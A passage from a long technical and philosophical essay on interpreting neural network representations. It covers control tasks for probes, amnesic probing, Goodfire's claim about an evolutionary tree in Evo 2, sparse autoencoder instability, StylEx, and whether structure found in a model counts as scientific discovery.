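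Control tasks can also mislead, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) showed. The study used a language model itself as the probe, by prompting it for the answer. This method scored 74.48 per cent on a random part-of-speech task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, which made it look unselective. But other tests in the study indicated that it was the most selective probe. The study explains that a representation can help with a random task, so success on that task need not come from the probe alone. For instance, a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes a random list of words easy to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. That is reasonable only if the control matches the shortcut a probe is most likely to take.

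*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls to check whether its probes relied on a shortcut. The probes predicted which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so they had found something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

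### Decodable and used

A property can be easy to decode and still make no difference to what a network does. At the last layer of the fruit network this follows from simple algebra. Suppose that colour lies along a direction $u$ of length 1. To remove it, a researcher subtracts that part of the representation:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The difference between any two class scores then changes by

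$$-(u \cdot h)\,(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot u$$

This is zero for every photograph if $u$ is one of the 62 directions that don't affect the fruit network's score differences. A probe could then read colour perfectly even though removing it would not change any answer. Colour in an earlier layer passes through further nonlinear steps, so the researcher has to remove it there and run the rest of the network to see whether the answers change.

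*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) tested whether language models trained to decide if one sentence follows from another encode properties that the task does not need. The researchers controlled the training data so that a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, could not help with the decision, and probes could still recover the property. Much of the information about it came from the word representations the models started with, which had been learned earlier from other text. In artificial tasks, models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties varied randomly. A successful probe therefore cannot show that the task required the property, or even that training on the task put it there.

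In *Amnesic Probing*, published the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses the properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe to find a property, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. An ordinary probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the damage from removing that property, so ranking properties by probe accuracy would not show which ones mattered for BERT's predictions.

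*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to the same gap in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of these areas predicts how people categorise the object.

Removing a property's direction can overstate or understate how much the network relies on that property. It can overstate this when the direction overlaps with that of another property. If the directions for colour and shape have a cosine of 0.6, removing colour shrinks the shape signal to 0.8 of its size, and a cosine of 0.95 leaves only 0.31. The network's accuracy might then fall because it can no longer recognise shapes. Removing random directions is a poor check for this error, since a random direction in 64 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to shape and barely affects it. Removal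 can also create a representation unlike any the later layers received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

Removing a direction does too little when the property survives in another form. It stops linear probes from detecting the property, but later layers are not linear and may still find what remains, as Song and Shmatikov's small conversion model did with censored representations. A network may also compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers disabled attention heads, components that move information between words in a language model, and later parts of the model partly compensated, to a degree that varied by input. In a comparable case they cite, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

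Even a clean effect shows only that a property matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, and predicting which quantities should change and which should not. In the fruit network, a researcher who thinks redness lowers the pear score could shift the representation of a green apple towards red. The pear score should then fall, while the output of a probe for the stalk should not change. If everything changes, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

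### The tree of life in a model of DNA

*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, needs all of these tests. It claims that Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA sequences one nucleotide (DNA letter) at a time, encodes the evolutionary relationships between species. Evo 2 is not a classifier, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy, but the question of what a probe has found is the same.

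Goodfire used more than 2,400 species of bacteria that biologists had already placed in an evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how many mutations separate them in 120 standard genes. Given the same gene from two close relatives, Evo 2 would compute almost identical representations because the inputs were almost identical, whether or not it had learned anything about evolution. Goodfire therefore sampled stretches of 4,000 letters at random from each genome, covering about 5 per cent of it, so that two relatives would seldom contribute the same gene. It then averaged the representations from layer 24 over the second half of each stretch.

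Goodfire next looked for a simple transformation of these averages that would give the distances in the tree directly. It learned a projection to ten dimensions, where distances between species had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones. When Goodfire held out whole branches, about a fifth of the species at a time, the correlation on those species was about 0.9. Learning the projection required the biologists' tree, so nobody could have done it before Darwin.

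In an online discussion in 2026, critics objected that averaging over random stretches of DNA doesn't remove the similarities that related bacteria share across the whole genome, such as the proportion of the letters G and C and how often short combinations of letters occur. A model that gave similar representations to DNA of similar composition would therefore place relatives close together without representing their ancestry. One critic compared this to probing a computer's memory during a video game, which might well reveal that the player was tired even though no part of the program computes tiredness.

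Goodfire's results support much of this objection. Another model could predict the positions of species in the ten-dimensional projection with a correlation of about 0.9, using only the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters. The remaining 19 per cent or so of the variation is unexplained, and might be noise or something deeper about ancestry. Goodfire compares composition to a writer's style and suggests that Evo 2 uses it to identify the species, which helps it predict the rest of the sequence. If so, distances in the model would follow the tree, as Goodfire says, without the model needing to represent the tree, as the critics argue.

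Goodfire could supply the missing baseline by fitting the same kind of projection directly to the letter frequencies and to representations from an untrained Evo 2, then comparing the correlations on held-out branches. If the frequencies alone also reached 0.9, there would be little reason to think the model makes evolutionary relationships easier to extract. Another test would use species whose letter frequencies don't match their ancestry. One order of bacteria, the Mycoplasmatales, already breaks the pattern when Goodfire measures distances as the shortest routes along links between neighbouring species. These bacteria have unusual, much reduced genomes, so their letter frequencies may be distorting the model's representations, though Goodfire suggests that the method of linking neighbours may fail for such an outlying group.

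Some of the critics wanted a stricter comparison, with a tree built from the representations. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for families of proteins in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. They built trees from the distances between representations and measured disagreement with the reference trees on a scale from 0, for identical branching, to 1. Evo 2 scored 0.84 on both of their collections. Trees based on counts of the positions at which two sequences differ scored 0.75, and a standard method that aligns the sequences first scored 0.65 on one collection and 0.32 on the other. However, they used distances between whole representations of individual sequences, whereas Goodfire averaged over each genome and learned which directions to keep. Goodfire's projection could therefore contain structure that this test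 would miss.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an informal attempt to repeat Goodfire's experiment, found the same but much weaker pattern in 2,458 species. The correlation for a ten-dimensional projection was 0.504, compared with Goodfire's 0.98, both on species used to fit the projection. The participants had less than five days and suspect that they chose their species less evenly than Goodfire did. They also noticed that one of Evo 2's training datasets has tags inserted into the DNA giving each organism's biological classification. If the model learned from those tags, part of the tree may have come from something close to labels.

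Goodfire did not remove any of this structure to see whether Evo 2 uses it. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* (2026) reports a removal test on a different model, MSA Pairformer, which predicts which parts of a protein touch each other. The model reads a set of related proteins and gives each one a weight. In the protein family that Arcadia examined most closely, the weights in some layers accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in evolutionary distance. Yet when Arcadia replaced the learned weights with equal ones in about 5,000 sets of proteins, average precision fell by only about 0.008, and many predictions improved. Precision did not clearly fall most for the sets whose weights best matched evolutionary distance. Arcadia suggests that the weights may have guided the model during training and become less important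 afterwards. Removing them from the finished model would not detect that earlier use.

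## Finding structure that nobody has named

Probes can test only for properties that someone has already thought of, such as the tree of life in Evo 2. Other methods first find groups or directions in the classifier's internal numbers, and researchers then work out what those represent.

### Grouping examples by how the classifier treats them

Sohoni and colleagues clustered a classifier's representations, while Kage and Andreadis cluster explanations of its answers. Their method, class introspection, explains each answer by calculating how much each input feature, such as a pixel, raised or lowered the class score. It then clusters the explanations for all the examples that the classifier put in one category. Two or more large clusters suggest that the category contains hidden subclasses.

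For a classifier that only adds up weighted features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's value, $r_i$ its value in a reference image and $w_i$ its weight. A feature that the classifier ignores has a weight of zero, so it cannot affect the clusters. If the fruit network ignores the background, apples on different tables will not form separate groups. By the same reasoning, class introspection will miss colour if a probe can decode it but the network doesn't use it.

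Kage and Andreadis tested the method on MNIST digits after giving 1s and 8s the same label. They reduced each explanation from 784 numbers to five, then used a clustering algorithm that joins points within a set distance of each other and treats isolated points as noise. The merged category split into two clusters. Clustering the raw pixels did not reveal this split, although it separated 0s from 1s when those shared a label. The researchers ran all 45 pairs of digits but gave no overall success rate.

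The result depends heavily on the distance setting. If it is too large, a whole category becomes one cluster, and if it is too small, most points become noise. Kage and Andreadis could tell when the setting was right only because they knew which digits they had merged.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, built the grouping into a probe. They gave the probe a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a phrase names an entity, and withheld the types that annotators had assigned, such as person or date. The probe has $N$ latent subclasses, each with its own weights $W_i$, and calculates

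$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i \cdot h}}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i \cdot h}}$$

Michael and colleagues trained a probe whose yes-or-no answer depends only on the total across its subclasses. The subclass distillation that Müller and colleagues developed at about the same time also uses only the total, but Michael and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the probe. They added two terms to the loss, one rewarding the probe for using many subclasses evenly and the other for assigning each phrase confidently to a single subclass. On BERT's representations of named entities, the probe effectively used 2.85 of its 32 subclasses without these terms and 7.00 with them, though its accuracy on the yes-or-no task fell from 96 to 88 per cent.

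Some subclasses matched the annotators' types. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score for people was 0.81 in ELMo and 0.48 in BERT, while the score for dates was 0.38 in ELMo and 0.70 in BERT. The annotators had separated numbers such as "three" from ordinals such as "third", but in both models the probe grouped numbers up to about seven with the ordinals and separated them from larger numbers. It also split some broad grammatical roles, such as the performer of an action, into several narrower ones.

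ELMo and BERT learned from text rather than category labels, so these results show what the method can find, not what classifiers encode. Michael and colleagues describe the method as a test with high specificity but low power. A subclass that matches a known category is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the representation, but the method can easily miss structure, especially rare subclasses.

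### Breaking representations into directions

Clustering puts each photograph in one group, but an apple can be both red and glossy. If each property has its own direction in the space of representations, a photograph can lie far along both. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, look for such directions without choosing the properties in advance. They place the representations of many images side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ and factorise it:

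$$\Phi = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ rank them by how much the representations vary along each one. A direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the classifier's answer, so Graziani and colleagues rank the directions again for each category. They multiply each image's position along a direction by the rate at which the category's probability changes in that direction, and look for directions where the average product is unusually high for that category. They then cluster the images that lie furthest along each top direction. If there are several clusters, they replace the direction with new ones that point to the clusters' centres.

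This last step is necessary because perpendicular directions can mix properties. Suppose half the apples are red and the other half glossy, and the network represents redness by the direction (1, 0) and gloss by (0.6, 0.8). The factorisation's first direction lies halfway between them, at (0.894, 0.447). Every apple, red or glossy, has a component of 0.894 along it, so the images furthest along it would be a mixture of red apples and glossy ones.

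Graziani and colleagues found a mixture like this in Inception V3, a standard ImageNet classifier. The top direction for police vans responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs' chests and paws. Clustering separated the police logo from the dog fur. The network's accuracy also depended on these directions. Removing the five most important ones for each category lowered accuracy on new images from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent, while setting random weights to zero lowered it to 73.4 per cent.

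A sparse autoencoder does not require its directions to be perpendicular, and it can have many more directions than the representation has numbers. It is a small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

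$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The first term measures how badly the active features reconstruct $h$. The second penalises using too many of them. In the simplest version, $S(f)$ is the sum of their strengths. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, about 40 features were active at a time. One feature in a larger autoencoder responded to Albert Einstein.

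Such features may not be the network's basic units, because the penalty can favour combinations. Suppose that redness and roundness have perpendicular directions of length 1. A red, round apple then needs two features at strength 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "red and round" feature can represent the same apple at strength $\sqrt2$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An autoencoder with room for the combined feature can therefore lower its loss by learning it, even if colour and shape vary independently. With three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn the nine combinations.

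Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke the Einstein feature down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words that begin with a capital E. It accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation among the first autoencoder's directions.

### Altering images to change the answer

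It can be hard to tell what a direction represents from numbers alone. StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), shows how an image would have to change to get a different answer. It trains a generator, a network that produces images, to turn each photograph $x$ into a realistic copy $x'$. The copy must look like the original and also get the same probabilities from the classifier $C$. One term in the loss enforces this:

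$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Without the classifier, the generator could leave out small details that determine the answer.

The generator has many internal settings that control how its images look. StylEx moves each setting up and down on a collection of images and measures how much the class score changes on average. It records the setting with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose scores that setting changed substantially, and repeats the search on the rest. A researcher can then see the same photograph with one attribute altered at a time.

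For a classifier that detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, changing up to ten attributes reversed the answer on all the images tested. When the researchers trained the generator without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, and they could not reverse any answers. For a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, which differ in more ways, changing ten attributes reversed 25 per cent of the answers, and changing 40 reversed 94 per cent.

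Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, report that the retinal attributes included hard exudates, deposits that doctors already knew as a sign of the disease, so this was a rediscovery. They also caution that StylEx "explains a classifier, not reality". For example, the cat and dog classifier treated an open mouth as evidence of a dog. That pattern may only reflect when people photograph their pets, which altering an image cannot test.

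### Removing what the labels explain

Labelled categories often dominate a representation and make subtler structure hard to see. In *What We Don't C*, Rogers, Croft and colleagues (2025) removed the known properties and studied what was left. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, rather than a classifier, but their method could be applied to any set of representations.

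One method is to train a second network, called a flow, to move points gradually from a normal distribution to the positions of the classifier's representations. During training, the flow also receives each image's known properties. Running it backwards then maps each representation to a point in the normal distribution. Because the flow already has the known properties, that point mostly needs to hold information about everything else.

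As a one-dimensional example, suppose a number in the representation averages 10 for apples, with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 for oranges, with a standard deviation of 2. The flow turns a random value $z$ into $10 + z$ for an apple and $20 + 2z$ for an orange. Running the flow backwards sends an apple at 11 and an orange at 22 to the same value, $z = 1$. That value no longer identifies the fruit, but it still shows that each one is one standard deviation above the average for its kind.

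Rogers and colleagues tested this on digits in random colours. They gave the flow the digit and the amounts of red and green, but not blue. Linear probes on what remained predicted the three known properties less accurately but could still recover blue. A two-dimensional map of the remainder showed a gradient of blue that had been hard to see in the original representations. Some information about the digit remained, perhaps because features such as straight strokes also help to identify a 1.

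They then used photographs of galaxies in ten shape categories. They removed each galaxy's category, ran the flow forwards again with the label "round", and compared the result with the original. The difference isolated features of the original category, while the background stayed the same. In one photograph, an imaging fault had coloured the lower half of a galaxy yellow, and the yellow also stayed. The information left after removing the category is whatever the labels don't explain, including artefacts. Rogers and colleagues assessed these images by eye and did not identify a new property of galaxies.

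The method can also remove too much. If oranges are heavier than apples and the representation reflects this, removing the label information also removes the difference in weight between the two fruits, even though weight was not one of the labels. The remainder shows only whether a fruit is heavy for its kind.

### From a direction to a name

With all these methods, a person has to decide what a cluster, direction or altered image represents. People usually look at the examples with the strongest responses and name what they have in common, but those examples often share several features.

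Suppose a direction responds to gloss, and the 20 photographs that score highest on it all show glossy red apples. "Red" and "glossy" fit all 20 equally well, so choosing between them requires photographs of apples with only one of the two properties. Among 200 new photographs, with 50 of each combination of red or green and glossy or matt, the direction would respond to the 100 glossy apples. Someone who predicted its responses from the name "red" would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

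Real examples are often ambiguous in this way. The direction that Graziani and colleagues found for zebras also responded to lines of text on a restaurant menu, so "black and white stripes" is a better name than "zebra coat". The group of small numbers that Michael and colleagues found may be ambiguous too. English writers often spell out small numbers and use figures for larger ones, so "written as a word" might describe many of the same examples as "small". Testing new sentences containing "3" and "twenty-seven" would help decide between the names.

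Tests with people do not always address this problem. Graziani and colleagues showed 30 participants four images from one direction and one from another, and the participants found the odd one out 88 per cent of the time. More than 91 per cent agreed with names that other participants had suggested. The images clearly had something in common, but people who see the same glossy red apples can easily agree on the wrong name. In the StylEx study, participants saw two examples of an attribute changing and had to recognise the same change in another animation. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier. This shows that an attribute changes images consistently, which is necessary for any name to be correct.

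To test machine-written descriptions of features, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to choose the feature's own description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the four wrong options described randomly chosen features, and a vague description may be enough to tell a feature for Einstein, say, from four unrelated ones.

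A stricter test would give new participants only the name and ask them to predict the responses to examples that were not used to choose it. These should include examples that produce weak responses and near misses, such as glossy green apples. As a further check, a generator like the one in StylEx could change an apple's colour without changing its gloss.

### When another run gives different features

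A feature with a well-chosen name may still disappear when a researcher repeats the analysis. Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes, counting two features as similar if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no similar feature in a smaller one with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding features like this to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. The larger autoencoders also combined simpler features, so no size gave a complete list of basic units.

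Features can differ even between autoencoders of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, shared only 30 per cent of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later estimated the probability that another run would produce a feature similar to each one they had found. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct representations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

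But unstable features could be more than noise, since several together may describe something that reappears in every run. Suppose that a network represents hue as a position on a circle. One autoencoder might describe it with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every hue. Each feature is 60° from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as similar by the 0.7 standard. Yet both sets lie in the same plane, so a researcher who compared planes instead of single features would see that the runs agreed. Even the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues leaves the individual directions open, because it determines a representation only up to a linear transformation.

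Networks that produce identical outputs can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel by pixel. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other conventionally to copy the first one's output. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing a single weight could alter the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture.

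Neither network is a classifier, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise about larger models. Still, two classifiers that give the same answers may organise their features very differently, so structure found in one may be due to chance in its training. Nguyen and Kornblith similarly found that networks trained from different seeds clustered the same images differently.

As with class scores, researchers can check for such accidents by training several networks independently, this time comparing which photographs activate their features. Suppose random starting weights have a 10 per cent chance of producing a particular grouping of apples by accident. The chance that five independent networks would all produce it this way is 1 in 100,000. But if someone photographed all the green apples on one kitchen counter, every network could learn to recognise the counter. Their groupings would then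 match however many networks were trained, because they all learned from the same photographs.

Repeating a result with different training data helps rule out a bias only if the data do not share it. ELMo and BERT have different designs and learned from different collections of text, yet the probes separated small numbers from large ones in both, so the separation is unlikely to be an accident of one model or one collection. It could still come from the habit of spelling out small numbers, which is common throughout written English. It could also reflect the annotated sentences, because Michael and colleagues trained the probes for both models on the same ones.

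Disagreement between models doesn't prove that a category isn't real, either. People are a real category, but the probe recovered them much more clearly from ELMo than from BERT. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent people less distinctly because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

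## What would make encoded structure a discovery

When separately trained networks all divide apples into the same two groups, the division may still reflect a habit that photographers share, or something that every fruit grower knows. Premise 5 says that what people read out of a classifier is true of the world and was unknown before, and is therefore a discovery. It combines four conditions, and a finding can meet some of them without the others:

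1. The structure belongs to the subject under study and is not an artefact of the data or the model.
2. Nobody already knew about it.
3. Someone states it in a form that could turn out to be wrong.
4. The statement passes a test that doesn't depend on the model.

### Objections to the four conditions

Artefacts are hard to separate from facts about the world because every regularity in a dataset has some real cause. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts future illnesses from hospital records. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes at so many routine check-ups that the frequency of the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Those decisions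 are real, so a pattern that is poor evidence about how a disease develops can still be good evidence about when doctors suspect it. Whether the pattern is an artefact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

The data processing inequality implies that anyone who had the photographs already had the information a classifier extracts from them, but they may not have drawn the conclusion. The second condition can therefore still be met. Similarly, mathematicians can learn something new from a proof even when the theorem follows from axioms they have accepted for centuries.

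The information scientist Don Swanson described a similar situation in medicine in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) and a companion paper on fish oil. Some published studies reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson combined their results and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small controlled trial published three years later, it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others. A pattern in a classifier starts with less support than Swanson's proposal did, because it comes from photographs rather than from statements that researchers had already tested. It is also hard to show that the pattern is new, since fruit growers may know things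 they have never written down.

Encoded structure may count as knowledge even if nobody can put it into words. An experienced taster can tell two varieties of apple apart without being able to say how, and most people would call that knowledge. A blind tasting would confirm the taster's skill, but not show which property of the apples it depends on. Any set of examples fits many descriptions of the structure, and these disagree about examples that nobody has seen.

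The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and no one does. Every Granny Smith apple examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All Granny Smiths are green" and "all Granny Smiths are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for apples picked in 2031.

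Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in grue's definition isn't a good reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman argued that we trust green because people have long used it to make predictions that came true.

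Classifiers raise the same problem. If all the training photographs came from two phones, a feature that tracked redness on those phones and something else on every other phone would give the same training loss as redness. Goodman's answer doesn't help much here, because a category nobody has used before has no record of success. As with the red and glossy apples, it helps more to test the classifier on examples where the rival descriptions differ, such as photographs from a third phone. Such tests can rule out the alternatives that someone has reason to suspect, but no number of tests can rule out every alternative like grue.

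The fourth condition is an independent test, which might use photographs from elsewhere, a chemical analysis of the apples or, in mathematics, a proof. A classifier's accuracy on new examples is not enough if they come from the same collection as the training set, as they usually do, because a network that recognised only the kitchen counter under the green apples would also be accurate.

The network deserves some credit even if a test is needed to confirm the grouping, because knowing what to test is valuable. If a researcher tested 1,000 ways of grouping apples at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and none of the groupings was real, about 50 would pass by chance. A researcher who tested only the grouping that a network suggested would run a 5 per cent risk of being misled, provided that the test used different apples from the training set.

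### Networks as microscopes

On the most optimistic view of premise 5, a trained network already contains knowledge and people only have to translate it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) attributes a version of this view to Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but stresses that the account is an interpretation. People would train a model to predict some data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use that to decide what to do. Olah calls this microscope AI and sees it as a possible alternative to AI systems that act in the world. For example, Google Translate gives users translations, whereas a microscope would give them the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program. In an earlier essay, Olah compared visualising a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches people something about the telescope but more about the stars.

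Olah also expects models to become easier to interpret as they improve, until they reach roughly human performance. Weaker models can't fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. InceptionV1, for example, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Beyond human performance, Olah expects models' concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien. If so, the concepts that are easiest to interpret will mostly be rediscoveries of ones people already have, and new concepts will tend to be the hardest to interpret.

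Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, finds no general reason to believe that the layers between a network's input and output represent anything in the world. The inputs and outputs do because people decided what those numbers would mean, but nobody decided this for the layers in between. Duede thinks that researchers who study how those layers produce the output slip too easily from interpreting the model into treating their results as facts about the world.

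One example is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material from its elements. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede objects that the developers had assumed from the start that the layers represented such things. This objection seems too strict here, because chemists established the periodic table without the network and can compare the groups with it, though they couldn't make this comparison if they didn't already have the table.

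Duede also argues that because networks spread information across their units, changing one weight or repeating the training can alter what every unit contributes, so there is little reason to expect a unit to have a fixed meaning. This is a good argument against reading single units, but it is weaker against structure that survives retraining, such as the planes that sparse autoencoders can share even when their individual features differ. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues would also provide the kind of general reason Duede is looking for, if real classifiers met its assumptions.

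Duede holds that if people could not interpret a network's contents even in principle, they would have no reason to believe those contents exist. This is a problem for Olah's alien concepts, but people can have evidence for a concept before they understand it. If a direction in the fruit network predicted which apples would rot first, growers would have good reason to take it seriously before anyone had named it.

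### Hypotheses first, justification later

A network can be useful to science even if it contains no knowledge. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on a distinction that goes back at least to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1938. How someone arrives at an idea belongs to the context of discovery, and the reasons for believing it belong to the context of justification.

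In Duede's scheme, researchers suppose that two sets of observations are related, collect data on both, and train a network to predict one from the other. If it predicts well, they have reason to think that a relationship exists, and they examine the network's behaviour to help them guess what the relationship is. They then refine the guess and justify it by means other than those that produced it. Duede's examples are a theorem about knots and a theory of earthquake aftershocks, neither of which depends on the network for its justification.

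Researchers who use a network in this way do not need to understand its inner workings, though they would need to if its output were itself the claim, as when a doctor relies on a network's diagnosis. "Discovery" also has a weaker meaning here than in premise 5, since even a false hunch belongs to the context of discovery.

Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between discovery within a model and discovery beyond it. Finding out how a network tells apples from pears is a scientific result about that network. It can also suggest a hypothesis about fruit, but the network may rely on different computations from the processes that generated its training data. Researchers can test the hypothesis with experiments, new data or other measurements. The tests should be independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model.

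Olah and Duede would both have reason to inspect a network. They differ mainly over how much to trust an interpretation of the network before anyone tests it, which depends on how often such interpretations turn out to be right. If 95 of the last 100 features that people identified in similar networks had passed independent tests, the next one would deserve some belief before it was tested, but if only ten had passed, it would only be worth testing.

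Rediscoveries are more valuable than they may seem, because they let researchers check what a network encodes against what is already known. Early users of telescopes could do a similar check by looking at a distant building and then walking up to it. But rediscoveries probably also make the method look better than it is, because people recognise a feature more easily when they already know what it corresponds to.

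### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject. The argument starts with a model simple enough to run by hand. Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if less than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not whether they had done so in any real one. Only years later was there evidence about real populations, and it was limited.

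Sullivan then compares three equally opaque networks. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Its link to the subject is strong, because dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, since nobody knows why many of the patterns in its records are associated with later illness.

The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it correctly identified the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But they also noted that the network picked up on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing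 to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network cannot explain how sexual orientation develops, however accurate it is.

Some philosophers accept Sullivan's argument only for a weak sense of understanding. They think that to explain something with a network, people must understand the network too. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares the networks that scientists use to highly idealised toy models, which can succeed without closely resembling their subjects. This comparison is close to Duede's description of the networks, but more hopeful. According to Jensen's summary of Sullivan's position in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), such models explain only how something could happen until researchers reduce the link uncertainty.

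Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to measure part of this uncertainty. They hold that a network represents the world only as a whole. One unit in an image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and they consider it hopeless to look for meaning in single parts. The whole network does, however, have a known ideal, the same one that Reizinger and colleagues used in their theorem. A perfectly trained classifier would give the true probability of each category:

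$$m(x) = P(Y \mid X = x)$$

Researchers can then use the network to answer any question that they could answer from $m$ and some knowledge of how the inputs vary together. Suppose that a network classifies fruit by colour $C$ and size $S$, and gives $m(C,S)$ as the probability of an apple. Someone wants to know how likely a red fruit is to be an apple. The answer is an average over the sizes that red fruit actually have:

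$$P(\text{apple} \mid C=\text{red}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,m(C,S) \mid C=\text{red}\,\right]$$

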